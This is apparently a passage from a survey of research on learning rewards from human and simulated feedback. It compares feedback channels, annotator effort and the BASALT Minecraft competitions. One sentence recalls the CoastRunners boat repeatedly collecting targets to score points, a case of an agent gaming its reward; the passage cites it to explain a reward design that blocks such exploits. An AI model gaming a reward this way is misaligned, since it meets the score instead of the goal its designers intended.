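The exceptions are more informative than the averages. On Ant, a task with a walking robot, human answers clearly beat simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told annotators to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The hidden reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so it has few chances to learn that overtaking earns points. Annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which the score does not, and their agent outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the real score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short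 clips of that game confuse people, a problem that simulated answers based on the score avoid.

The standard robot rewards penalise large torques, which a person watching a video cannot see. The researchers removed this penalty from the hidden reward to make the comparison fair, because otherwise the simulated feedback would have been based on information that no annotator had.

### Teachers with set faults

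The program in these experiments never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated teachers that do, with one fault each:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always names the clip with the higher hidden reward |
| Noisy | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
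| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Tying | Declares a draw if the two totals are close |

The short-sighted teacher simulates a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the weight and the first carries 0.06%. The skipping teacher counts a clip as poor if its total reward is less than a tenth of the current agent's average for a clip of that length. The tying teacher counts two clips as close if their total rewards differ by less than that amount. This threshold rises as the agent improves.

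Lee and colleagues tested two methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE, which rescores the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes, did better in most environments. Both methods worked fairly well with the oracle, skipping and tying teachers, none of which ever picks the wrong clip. On the four-legged robot, one of the harder tasks, the skipping and tying teachers even led to better results than the oracle. Perhaps a forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model on a difference that hardly matters. This result is a reason for benchmark designers to offer annotators "draw" and "cannot compare" buttons, which take almost no effort to add.

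Wrong answers from the noisy and mistaken teachers often made both methods perform poorly. Treating each answer as only 95% certain, a common remedy, helped only marginally. Lee and colleagues also tested the short-sighted teacher but drew no conclusion about it.

It is hard to estimate from these results how much human errors would hurt performance, because the noisy teacher has the same β on every task although the rewards have different scales. If two clips differ by 1 point, the teacher picks the worse one 27% of the time. If the task's designer had multiplied all rewards by ten, it would pick the worse one about once in 20,000 comparisons. The teacher's error rate therefore depends on each task's reward scale, and the benchmark doesn't match it to a real annotator's error rate on any task.

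Simulation also makes it easy to request more feedback than people would give. Some of the robot-arm runs used up to 20,000 answers. At the 2017 annotators' pace of three to five seconds per answer, giving that many would take 17 to 28 hours for one run of one task. A method can rank first on such a benchmark and still be impractical for a team with a ten-hour limit like BASALT's.

### Environments that reveal the goal

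An agent may also do well on the hidden reward without learning much from the feedback, because the environment can reveal the goal. Shah and colleagues raise this objection in the BASALT proposal, citing the success of curiosity-driven agents on Atari games and of agents trained with a constant reward on Hopper.

The Hopper experiment used GAIL, an imitation method that trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and rewards the agent when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The experimenters fixed the classifier's output at a constant value, so the agent received a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, at every step, whatever it did. An attempt ends when the robot falls, so the agent could increase its total reward only by staying up longer. It reached a score of 1,000, about a third of expert level, with no information about what the expert had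 done.

A feedback method's score on such a task includes whatever the agent would have achieved without feedback. B-Pref divides each score on its walking tasks by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so the Hopper agent would score roughly 0.33 without learning anything from feedback. Such tasks can also distort a ranking by favouring methods that explore more. PEBBLE begins with a phase in which the agent seeks out unfamiliar situations without any reward, so Lee and colleagues gave every method in their comparison the same phase.

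A learned reward can be substantially wrong and still produce good behaviour. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found that a learned reward's correlation with the hidden reward was only weakly related to the agent's final score. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, agents came close to expert level with rewards that correlated poorly with the hidden one, while on Ant the correlation was high and the agents were mediocre. Metz and colleagues conclude that different rewards can teach equally effective behaviour. Another possible explanation for Humanoid is that the standard version of the task ends an attempt when the robot falls, so any reward that is positive on most steps encourages it to stay on its feet.

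One way to answer the objection is to stop the endings of attempts from giving the agent information about the task. Christiano and colleagues removed the rule that ended an attempt when a robot fell. They also stopped telling the Atari agents when they had lost a life or when a game was over, so that play looked like one endless game. Instead, they put a penalty into the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn about from the answers. This deals with information from endings but not with curiosity, since an agent that plays badly still sees fewer new screens.

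Another way to test whether an agent learns from feedback rather than from cues in the environment is to choose a goal that the environment does not suggest. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do backflips with 900 answers in under an hour, and trained a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars, although the game rewards overtaking them. Neither staying alive nor curiosity would produce these behaviours, so they are convincing evidence that the agents learned from the feedback. However, the researchers gave the answers themselves and judged the results from videos, which lacks the repeatability of a hidden score. BASALT takes the same approach on a larger scale, in an open world.

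Benchmark designers can also measure how well an agent scores without feedback. They can train the same agent on a constant reward and on pure curiosity, publish both scores, and credit a feedback method only with its improvement over these baselines. This requires two extra sets of runs and no human time.

### Comparing feedback channels

Simulation makes it possible to try many feedback channels on the same task. Metz and colleagues simulated six of them in ten environments: six walking or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. They first trained expert agents on the hidden reward and saved copies at different stages of training, which supplied clips of good and bad behaviour up to 50 steps long. From these they produced the feedback:

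- **Ratings.** The program divides the range of clip scores into ten equal bands and gives each clip a mark from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons.** The program names the better of two clips and leaves out pairs with very similar scores.
- **Corrections.** The best expert starts from the same situation as a clip, and the program keeps its attempt if it scores higher.
- **Demonstrations.** The learner sees the expert's attempts on their own and treats them as better than random behaviour.
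- **Descriptions.** The program sorts moments of behaviour into groups of similar ones and reports the average reward of each group.
- **Descriptive preferences.** The program says which of two such groups is better.

The two descriptive channels generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no special advantage. Some channels matched the expert in three environments, but in others, such as Ant and the swimming robot, all channels did much worse than training on the true reward.

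Metz and colleagues then added noise to the rewards used to generate the feedback. The rewards learned from descriptions were least affected, while those learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the hidden reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent's final performance, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly reverses answers about nearly equal clips, so the learner learns mainly from the clear cases. This explanation is consistent with the benefit of ties in B-Pref.

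The success of descriptions is little evidence that they would work with human feedback. The program made 10,000 groups and gave the exact average reward for each, which together closely approximate the hidden reward function. A person would have to rate thousands of sets of joint angles and speeds. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback in practice would be difficult.

Averaging the rewards learned from all six channels matched the best single channel on one robot but did no better than the average channel on another. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead learned a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals together. Their method uses a separate formula for how each type of feedback depends on that reward, much as the choice formalism does. They tested it on three small grid worlds and three simple control tasks, with scores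 scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible.

With all four channels, the method was best or nearly best on four of the six tasks. But in the grid worlds it had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration, 385 pieces of feedback in all, whereas the version with only comparisons had 64. An appendix repeats the experiment with the same total for every version:

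| Grid world | All four channels, 385 items | All four channels, 64 items | Comparisons only, 64 items | Demonstrations and ratings, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 100.0 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 99.1 |
| Sparse reward | 100.0 | 52.9 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| Trap | 95.3 | 46.3 | 74.5 | 55.5 |

With equal totals, the four-channel version no longer leads in any grid world. Most of these averages have a standard error of 5 to 12 points, so the small differences mean little, but the fall from the first column to the second is large. In the control tasks, combinations matched or beat the best single channel, partly because nearly all versions scored close to 100 on two of the three tasks. Combining two suitable channels therefore looks more promising than using a little of each, and which two are suitable depends on the task.

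The choice of feedback items can matter as much as the channel. Larian and colleagues compared what each channel reveals about the reward. They also trained learners in a set of small worlds and tested them in ten new ones. When the teacher chose the most informative worlds and feedback, learners made almost no errors in the new worlds with any channel. When the teacher chose the same number of items at random, errors remained. In the worlds with lava, random stop signals worked better than random comparisons, because the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random attempts rarely differed in whether they touched it. Results on a benchmark that supplies ready-made comparisons therefore depend partly on how the pairs were selected.

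### Equal numbers, unequal effort

None of these three studies matched the feedback channels by human effort. Metz and colleagues used 10,000 items of each type. Baur and colleagues used different numbers of items for each channel in the main experiment and equal totals in the appendix, where a demonstration counts the same as a rating. Larian and colleagues also counted items.

The time one feedback channel takes relative to another varies greatly from task to task. At the pace of the 2017 annotators, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. Nobody knows how long 10,000 demonstrations on Humanoid would take, since people cannot easily control a robot with so many joints. In BASALT's waterfall task, by contrast, a judge took nearly five minutes over each comparison, three and a half times as long as a player needed to do the task.

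In one of Larian and colleagues' grid worlds, a single demonstration narrowed down the reward about as far as demonstrations ever did, and comparisons caught up after 15 to 20 questions. If each comparison takes three to five seconds, a demonstration saves time only if it takes less than about 45 to 100 seconds. If each comparison takes as long as in the waterfall task, the limit is over an hour. The simulation gives the number of comparisons needed to match a demonstration, but measuring how long each comparison takes requires real annotators.

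### Written comments from a language model

A program cannot easily turn a hidden reward into a helpful written comment, so researchers who study written feedback use a language model as the annotator. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model answer, gave it a written comment and let it try again. They wanted the model to do better on its first try, when no comment is available. One of their methods trains the model to give its improved second answers on the first try. The other also trains it to predict the comment. Both methods beat every alternative they tried on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. The first was stronger in creative writing, and the second was stronger in mathematics and puzzles.

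*MulFeRL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses comments only when an automatic score doesn't help. It builds on GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that samples several answers to a problem, checks them and reinforces those that did better than the rest. When all eight answers sampled for a problem are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing. GPT-4o then writes a short comment with the main error and steps to fix it, and the model tries eight more times, for up to two extra rounds. If some of the new answers are correct, GRPO can contrast them with the wrong ones. If all are correct, the method contrasts them with the failures from the previous round.

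Li and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them without comments on eight sets of questions, five of them in mathematics. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO, no comments | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Song and colleagues' comment-predicting method | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

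The gain over GRPO is about 7 percentage points for both models. Song and colleagues' method gained only 1.5 points on one model and lost half a point on the other. Song and colleagues reported stronger results in their own experiments, but Li and colleagues used different training problems and their own set-up.

A test with different commentators suggests that MulFeRL's lead over GRPO is not explained by its extra attempts at hard problems alone. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the comments for Qwen3-4B, accuracy was 61.3%, practically the same as with GRPO, despite the extra attempts. Accuracy was 65.6% when an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B wrote the comments and 68.4% when GPT-4o did. The quality of the comments clearly matters, but a commentator no more capable than the model being trained was enough to produce well over half of the gain.

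These experiments do not show that comments can replace a scoring rule. MulFeRL depends on an automatic check of every answer to decide when to ask for a comment and what to reinforce. That suits mathematics, but the waterfall task has no such check. Song and colleagues included creative writing, which is closer to the tasks that benchmarks for human feedback are meant to cover.

This feedback would also take a person much more effort. GPT-4o writes one short comment on a group of eight answers, each of which may run to 8,000 tokens, or very roughly 6,000 words. If all eight were that long, an annotator would have to read 48,000 words of faulty mathematics to write the comment, which would take about three hours. A benchmark with ten hours of annotator time could collect three such comments.

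### What simulation cannot show about people

In most of the experiments above, the simulated annotator bases its answers on a reward function, so the method works only on tasks that don't need human feedback. To simulate an annotator for the waterfall task, someone would first have to write a reward function that measures how scenic a picture is.

Simulations can also be circular. Baur and colleagues generated comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and then fitted them with the same formula, which guarantees that the learner has the right model of its annotator. They also tested what happens when the learner's assumptions are wrong. In the cliff and sparse-reward worlds, they made the comparisons almost random while the learner still assumed they were careful, and the four-channel version kept 90% of its score. When they did the same to the demonstrations, it kept only 38% to 50%, although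 only one of the 385 pieces of feedback was a demonstration. The learner treated that demonstration as almost perfectly reliable, so the other 384 items could not outweigh it. A simulation can show which assumption is dangerous, but not whether real demonstrators violate it.

The simulated people also behave in simple ways. The supervisor who sends stop signals in this study reacts to accumulated mistakes, but keeps only a tenth of the earlier total at each step, so after two steps it has forgotten 99% of an error. Real supervisors may remember errors for longer, or miss them because they aren't watching. The errors of the noisy and mistaken teachers in B-Pref are independent of one another, whereas real annotators may all misunderstand the instructions in the same way. Metz and colleagues, who used Gaussian noise, recommend experiments with human subjects to measure how large the errors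 in each channel are.

Human feedback that differs from the hidden reward can help the agent learn. In Enduro, contractors rewarded near-misses, applying a slightly different criterion from the hidden reward, and the agent learned more as a result. Researchers could not detect this benefit using a benchmark with simulated annotators, because it treats every departure from the hidden reward as a mistake.

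## Experiments in which real people give richer feedback

Many methods for learning from human feedback have had little testing with real people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons. Researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms in that review on anyone but themselves. Experiments with outside participants cover several richer feedback channels, from marks on a video to written comments, but few measure how much human time each channel takes.

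### Marking moments in an attempt

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents at DeepMind in a simulated house called the Playhouse. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions for five minutes, and another, the solver, carries them out or answers. Two such sessions differ in their rooms, instructions and conversation, so it is hard for anyone to say which went better. Abramson and colleagues therefore asked annotators to compare moments within a single session. Their method had five steps:

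1. They trained a solver by behavioural cloning on sessions between two people.
2. People played the setter with this agent. In some sessions a second person watched, took over when the agent was failing, and then handed back control.
3. Annotators browsed the recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and knocking over other objects a negative one.
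4. A reward model learned to give each moment a value U, representing how well the session had gone so far. If all the marks between two moments were positive, the later moment counted as the preferred one. If all were negative, the earlier one did. The model ignored pairs with mixed marks between them.
5. The agent practised with replays of recorded setters and received the change in U as its reward at every step. It also continued to learn from human demonstrations.

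The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values of U at two moments in place of the rewards of two attempts.

Apart from the discounting of later rewards, the rewards in a session add up to U at the end minus U at the start. If dropping the duck lowers U by as much as picking it up raised it, an agent can't collect points by picking up the duck repeatedly, the way the boat in CoastRunners did with its targets.

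Annotators made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. The recordings would take about 30,000 hours to watch at normal speed, although annotators could skim them. Abramson and colleagues do not report how long the marking took or how often annotators agreed, and most sessions had only one annotator.

On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, the agent trained by behavioural cloning had stopped improving, and training on the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate. In live sessions, people judged the new agent successful 89% of the time, which was about 93% of the success rate of human solvers and significantly higher than the cloned agent's rate. On tests that people scored, the new agent also outperformed a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. The improvement over cloning was greater for moving and handling objects than for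 answering questions.

Cloning is a weak comparison for judging the feedback channel, because the improved agent had the annotators' marks in addition to all of the cloned agent's data. No group of annotators spent the same hours on comparisons or on ratings of whole sessions instead. The way researchers use the marks also matters, because a reward model trained to predict them directly led to a significantly worse agent than the one that compared moments.

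Marks also have a weakness on long tasks. The method gives every mark the same weight, and Abramson and colleagues warn that annotators may focus on local progress and so train a short-sighted agent. In the waterfall task, for example, the agent must walk away from its waterfall to take a good picture. If annotators often marked walking away as a mistake, the agent might learn to stay too close.

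### Human answers and simulated ones

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a shared interface for collecting comparisons and ratings of recorded behaviour, along with three other types of feedback:

- **Attributes.** The annotator compares two clips separately on qualities such as speed or how human the movement looks.
- **Boxes.** The annotator indicates which objects on the screen matter. The software outlines everything first, so she only has to remove the irrelevant ones.
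- **Key moments.** The annotator marks the important points in a clip, such as picking up a key or opening a door.

About 100 paid workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning supplied the data. They compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of 29 tasks, involving such things as walking robots, robot hands, Atari games and simulated driving. For one more task, they compared 4,000 pairs by attribute. The clips lasted two to four seconds.

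To improve the answers, the researchers gave the workers five worked examples for each task and discarded labels from workers who did badly on a small set of questions that experts had already answered. They tested these measures on a task in which a car turns left at a junction. The examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and with both, the workers agreed with the experts 98% of the time.

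That figure measures rule-following more than judgement. For the left turn, workers were instructed to prefer a car that reaches its goal, then one that avoids a collision, then the faster one, and to call a draw if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres a second. These instructions are nearly a reward function in words. For several Atari games, workers were to prefer the clip that scored more. Detailed instructions make answers more reliable, but they also remove some of the reason for asking people.

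Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on stored recordings, using a reward model learned either from the workers' comparisons or from a program's. The average scores on nine walking-robot datasets were as follows, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level:

| Learning algorithm | Reward model | Simulated answers | Human answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 | 81.6 |
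| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| CQL | Simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 | 78.3 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | 78.3 |
| TD3BC | Simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 | 76.5 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 76.5 |

The simple network scores each step separately, while the transformer takes earlier steps into account. With TD3BC, the same human answers gave results 23 points worse than simulated answers with one reward model and 8 points better with the other. An experiment with a single algorithm could therefore have made human feedback look either better or worse than simulated feedback.

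On all five Atari games, human answers gave a higher average score than simulated answers, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was tiny compared with the variation between runs. It was large only in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 against 8,171). Human answers had failed in Qbert in 2017, possibly because short clips confused people. Yuan and colleagues also used short clips, but asked their annotators to play each game for at least ten minutes first. This may have helped, although the agents also learned differently. In the driving tasks, agents trained on human answers succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for simulated answers and 70% for a carefully written reward with eight components.

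The recordings already contained fairly competent behaviour, and the experiments did not include an agent trained on them with a constant reward, so it is unclear how much of any score came from the feedback. With only 100 comparisons, showing workers pairs on which several reward models disagreed raised the score from 47 to 64 on a maze task and from 43 to 63 on a hopping robot task.

Yuan and colleagues tested two of the richer channels on a smaller scale. They used attributes to train a walking robot whose speed, posture and human likeness could be adjusted. Five people then watched three videos without knowing the settings. All five correctly picked the most human-like, and four correctly picked the least. Feedback on key moments raised the average score from 60 to 132 in one maze and from 97 to 151 in another, with wide variation between runs. The researchers did not compare either channel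 with another, which they left to future work, and they do not report annotation times.

### Ratings on people's own scales

In Kharyal and colleagues' user study, eight participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a one-legged robot hopping forwards (Hopper), or both. They could choose their own scale, extend it if they saw something worse than their lowest grade, and skip clips they were unsure about. Each used between 4 and 12 grades, and some gave a particular grade only once. Hopper clips ran for up to 200 steps because the researchers had found 50 steps too few to judge the behaviour.

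Participants often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar rewards from the environment, whereas a simulated annotator would have rated those clips alike. Kharyal and colleagues treat this as evidence of preferences that the programmed reward does not capture. This is plausible, since the instructions for Reacher favoured slow, controlled movements and staying near the target, but careless or inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. Having each participant rate some clips twice would help to distinguish the two explanations.

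The study used these ratings to compare two learning methods. The older one, RbRL, assigns each grade a fixed band of predicted reward and pushes each clip's predicted reward towards the middle of its band. The new one, R4, uses only the order of the grades and ignores the size of the gaps between them, which is useful when people grade on different scales. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and applies a penalty equal to the average squared difference between rank and grade. If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

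With 100 ratings from each participant, R4 produced better agents than RbRL in both environments. The average final score was 1,410 for R4 and 724 for RbRL on Hopper, and −27.7 and −44.6 on Reacher. Agents trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than those trained on human ones. However, the final score is the environment's own reward, so an agent that had learned a participant's preferences would have scored lower where they differed from that reward.

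Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Mental demand and effort both averaged 2.29. The first three participants did not receive the questionnaire, so these averages come from very few people. Nobody in the study made pairwise comparisons, so the low workload is not evidence that ratings are easier than comparisons. The study took about an hour, so a participant spent at most about 23 seconds on each of the 159 Reacher clips.

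### Marking faults in text

Long answers from a language model have the same credit assignment problem as long attempts in Minecraft, since a choice between two answers does not show which sentences were at fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark irrelevant phrases and false statements, and to indicate missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each type of fault, so that the language model received a reward after each phrase or sentence as well as at the end. They also trained a conventional reward model on separate comparisons of whole answers by the same group of workers.

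Each task took about six minutes per question. Workers agreed more often on each type of fault than on which answer was better, but they rarely marked exactly the same words. The reward model for missing information correctly predicted which of two answers people judged more complete 71% of the time. The model trained on overall comparisons correctly predicted overall choices 57% of the time, not far above chance.

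Judges then compared the finished language models on 200 questions. The model trained on marked faults gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges came from the same group of workers as in training and used the same categories of fault. The evidence for a benefit is therefore strongest on the criteria the marked-fault model was trained to satisfy.

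*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing only the feedback channel. Annotators read two long answers to the same question, marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. Reading and judging the answers evidently took most of the time in both cases.

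Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. The language model that had written the answer then revised these passages one at a time, from left to right. Each revision produced a training pair, with the new version preferred to the previous one. Four people judged the resulting models in 263 comparisons, which gave these Elo ratings:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1383 |
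| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against the first revision | 1525 |
| Original answer against the full revision | 1612 |
| Each revision against the previous one, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Each revision against the previous one, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The version trained on all revisions gained 251 points over the starting model, three times as much as the version trained on choices. Cutting the revision training pairs to 277 lowered the gain by only 14 points, so most of the advantage did not come from having more pairs. The 169-point gap between the two channels means the model trained on revisions should win 73% of comparisons against the one trained on choices, but the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81% of comparisons. An AI judge that made many more comparisons also found a large gap.

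The channels also differed in two other ways. Models trained on revisions were first fine-tuned on the fully revised answers, while the model trained on choices was not. This extra stage alone did not improve the rating, which stayed at 1377, but it may have made the later training more effective. More importantly, only one channel let the language model revise its answers. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test revisions without human marks, so some of the gain may come from revision itself. A test of this could have the model revise the losing answer in each pair when told only that the answer had lost.

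### Writing comments

People can also write down what is wrong instead of marking a passage. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) collected three kinds of feedback on summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, the same worker chose between two summaries, commented on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A language model wrote five revisions based on the comment and selected the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions.

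With up to 5,000 comments, this worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on summaries people had written. A good comment can replace a demonstration if the model can carry it out, but models in 2023 often failed to do so. When told to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. Comments are more useful to more capable models, so a ranking of feedback channels based on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

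The best system combined comments and comparisons. It wrote 64 summaries for each post and used a reward model trained on comparisons to choose one. Judges preferred its choice to the human-written summary 50.8% of the time. The combined system outperformed those that used either channel alone, but it required two sets of human answers and much more computing per summary. Pairs of workers agreed on 70% of a selected sample of comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues give no agreement figure for comments, which would be hard to define because two people can write about different faults and both be right.

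The same difficulty affects marks on text. CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47 when annotators chose between answers, but almost no agreement on the exact passages they marked or their reasons. As they point out, annotators did not have to mark every fault, so a missing mark is not a disagreement. A better test would show annotators each other's marks and ask whether they accept them.

### The time each channel takes

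Published comparisons of the time needed for detailed and overall feedback differ mainly in what they required for the overall task. *CQA-Eval* (2025) is about judging, not training, but it made the same comparison. Its annotators assessed answers to medical questions either as a whole or sentence by sentence.

| Study | Overall feedback | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 6 minutes to compare four answers | 6 minutes to mark faults in one answer |
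| CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 seconds to compare two answers | 455 seconds to mark and compare two answers |
| *CQA-Eval* | 239 seconds to assess one answer | 460 seconds to assess one answer by sentence |

In Wu and colleagues' study, workers took as long to mark the faults in one answer as to compare four. Their conclusion that marking takes no longer than comparing is therefore true per question, but marking took four times as long per answer. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, the annotators had to study both texts closely anyway, so marking them added little time. In *CQA-Eval*, assessing every sentence took nearly twice as long as an overall assessment, but assessing only three sentences took about as long as an overall assessment and gave the same level of agreement as assessing them all.

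More detailed feedback does not always improve agreement either. In *CQA-Eval*, one version of sentence-by-sentence assessment raised the agreement score for correctness from 0.24 to 0.43, and another raised it to 0.27. For relevance, the two versions lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.32 and 0.29. This may be because a sentence is often correct or incorrect by itself, whereas its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Judging the picture in the waterfall task may be more like judging relevance.

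Detailed feedback can even be a poor use of a budget. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) compares overall preferences between generated images with labels for separate qualities, such as image quality and how well the picture matches the request. For the same budget, reward models trained on overall preferences fitted people's choices better than those trained on the detailed labels. The comparison assumes that every additional label costs the same. An annotator who has already looked at a picture may need only a moment to answer another question about it, in which case detailed labels would cost less than assumed.

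None of these studies reports the gain per human hour. CH-Wang and colleagues' figures come closest, with three times the improvement for 9% more time per pair, but the interval is wide and they did not test revision without marks. The experiments with agents in simulated worlds do not allow even this estimate.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The natural unit of cost is paid human time. The total should include time spent on reading instructions, practice, and answers that the researchers later discard. For DeepMind's method, it should also include the time of the people who played the setter. If a method needs experts to write worked examples, their time should be counted too, at a higher rate.

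Annotators should come from the same pool and be randomly assigned to a feedback channel. If one person marks the faults in two answers and then chooses between them, the marking may change her choice. A separate group that only makes comparisons would avoid this.

Each channel should start from the same model and have the same computing budget, counting any computing used for revisions by a language model. Researchers should tune the learning method separately for each channel, because Yuan and colleagues' results with TD3BC show how easily a poor match between the feedback and the reward model could be mistaken for a weakness of the feedback. New judges should then choose between the finished agents without a checklist taken from one of the channels.

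It is harder to decide whether to hold the examples constant. Using the same clips or answers for every channel isolates the channel's effect but can put one channel at a disadvantage. Comparisons are most useful on carefully chosen pairs, while a comment may be most useful on an attempt that fails in an interesting way. A benchmark meant to help people choose a method should fix the hours and let each method select its own examples, as BASALT's ten-hour limit allows, while a study of the channels themselves should fix the examples. In either case, researchers should measure performance at several points, such as after one, three and ten hours, because a channel that produces quick gains early may add little later.

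## The BASALT competitions: tasks, rules and results

In the studies above, researchers chose which feedback channels to test. The MineRL BASALT competitions, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, left that choice to outside teams. People then judged all the teams' agents on the same tasks.

### Four tasks and their lengths

Participants and judges read the same short English descriptions of the tasks. The 2022 versions asked for the following:

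- **Cave.** The agent starts on a plain and must end the attempt inside a cave. It may not dig down from the surface to find one.
- **Waterfall.** The agent builds a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and takes a scenic picture of it.
- **Animal pen.** The agent starts in a village and builds a pen next to one of the houses. The pen needs a gate and at least two animals of one kind, and the agent must not harm the village, for example by taking animals from an existing pen.
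- **House.** The agent builds a new house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, again without doing any harm. It then turns round slowly to show the walls and roof.

Experienced players recorded demonstrations under the same time limits as the agents, at the game's 20 steps a second:

| Task | Time limit | Steps | Average demonstration | Demonstrations the player ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
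| Cave | 3 minutes | 3,600 | 60 seconds | 93% |
| Waterfall | 5 minutes | 6,000 | 84 seconds | 98% |
| Animal pen | 5 minutes | 6,000 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| House | 12 minutes | 14,400 | 391 seconds | 92% |

In the paper on the BEDD dataset, Milani and colleagues suggest using average demonstration length as a rough measure of a task's difficulty. By this measure the house is by far the hardest task and the cave the easiest, as the organisers intended. The last column gives less support for this ranking, since players ended the cave task themselves about as rarely as the house task. However, that column does not measure quality, and in 67 of the cave recordings the player found a cave and kept exploring.

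The results of the first contest fit the measure for the house task but not for the cave task. On the house task, all ten teams and the organisers' behavioural-cloning baseline scored between −0.12 and 0.18, a spread smaller than the typical uncertainty in one agent's rating. On the cave task, the best teams clearly beat the baseline but succeeded far less often than people do. Shah and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of this "easy" task was one reason few teams took part, because it made quick iteration hard. A team learns little from changing its agent if the old and new versions both fail.

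The time a skilled person needs for a task doesn't reliably show how hard it is for an agent when the person relies on an ability that the agent lacks. Someone who knows Minecraft recognises a cave at a glance, whereas a 2021 agent had to learn what caves look like, and the organisers supplied only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task.

Longer tasks also tend to require memory. AIcrowd, which hosted the contests, pointed out in 2021 that the baseline agent had no memory, so it had little way to distinguish a waterfall it had made from one it had found. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a similar problem in the stronger 2022 baseline, which used only a short stretch of recent observations and so had trouble with long-term planning on the waterfall, pen and house tasks. A benchmark could therefore publish each task's length along with how far back an agent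 must remember to do it well.

### What the rules allowed

Shah and colleagues proposed a "no-holds-barred" contest in which participants could use almost any method, because nobody restricts how people build AI systems for real tasks. The main exception was that participants could not extract information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the contest's interface provided, since the real world offers no such source. This also applied during training, so a team could not read from the game whether the agent was in a village and turn that into a reward, even if the finished agent saw only the screen. The 2022 rules, in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, expressly allowed hard-coded movements and computer vision for detecting objects.

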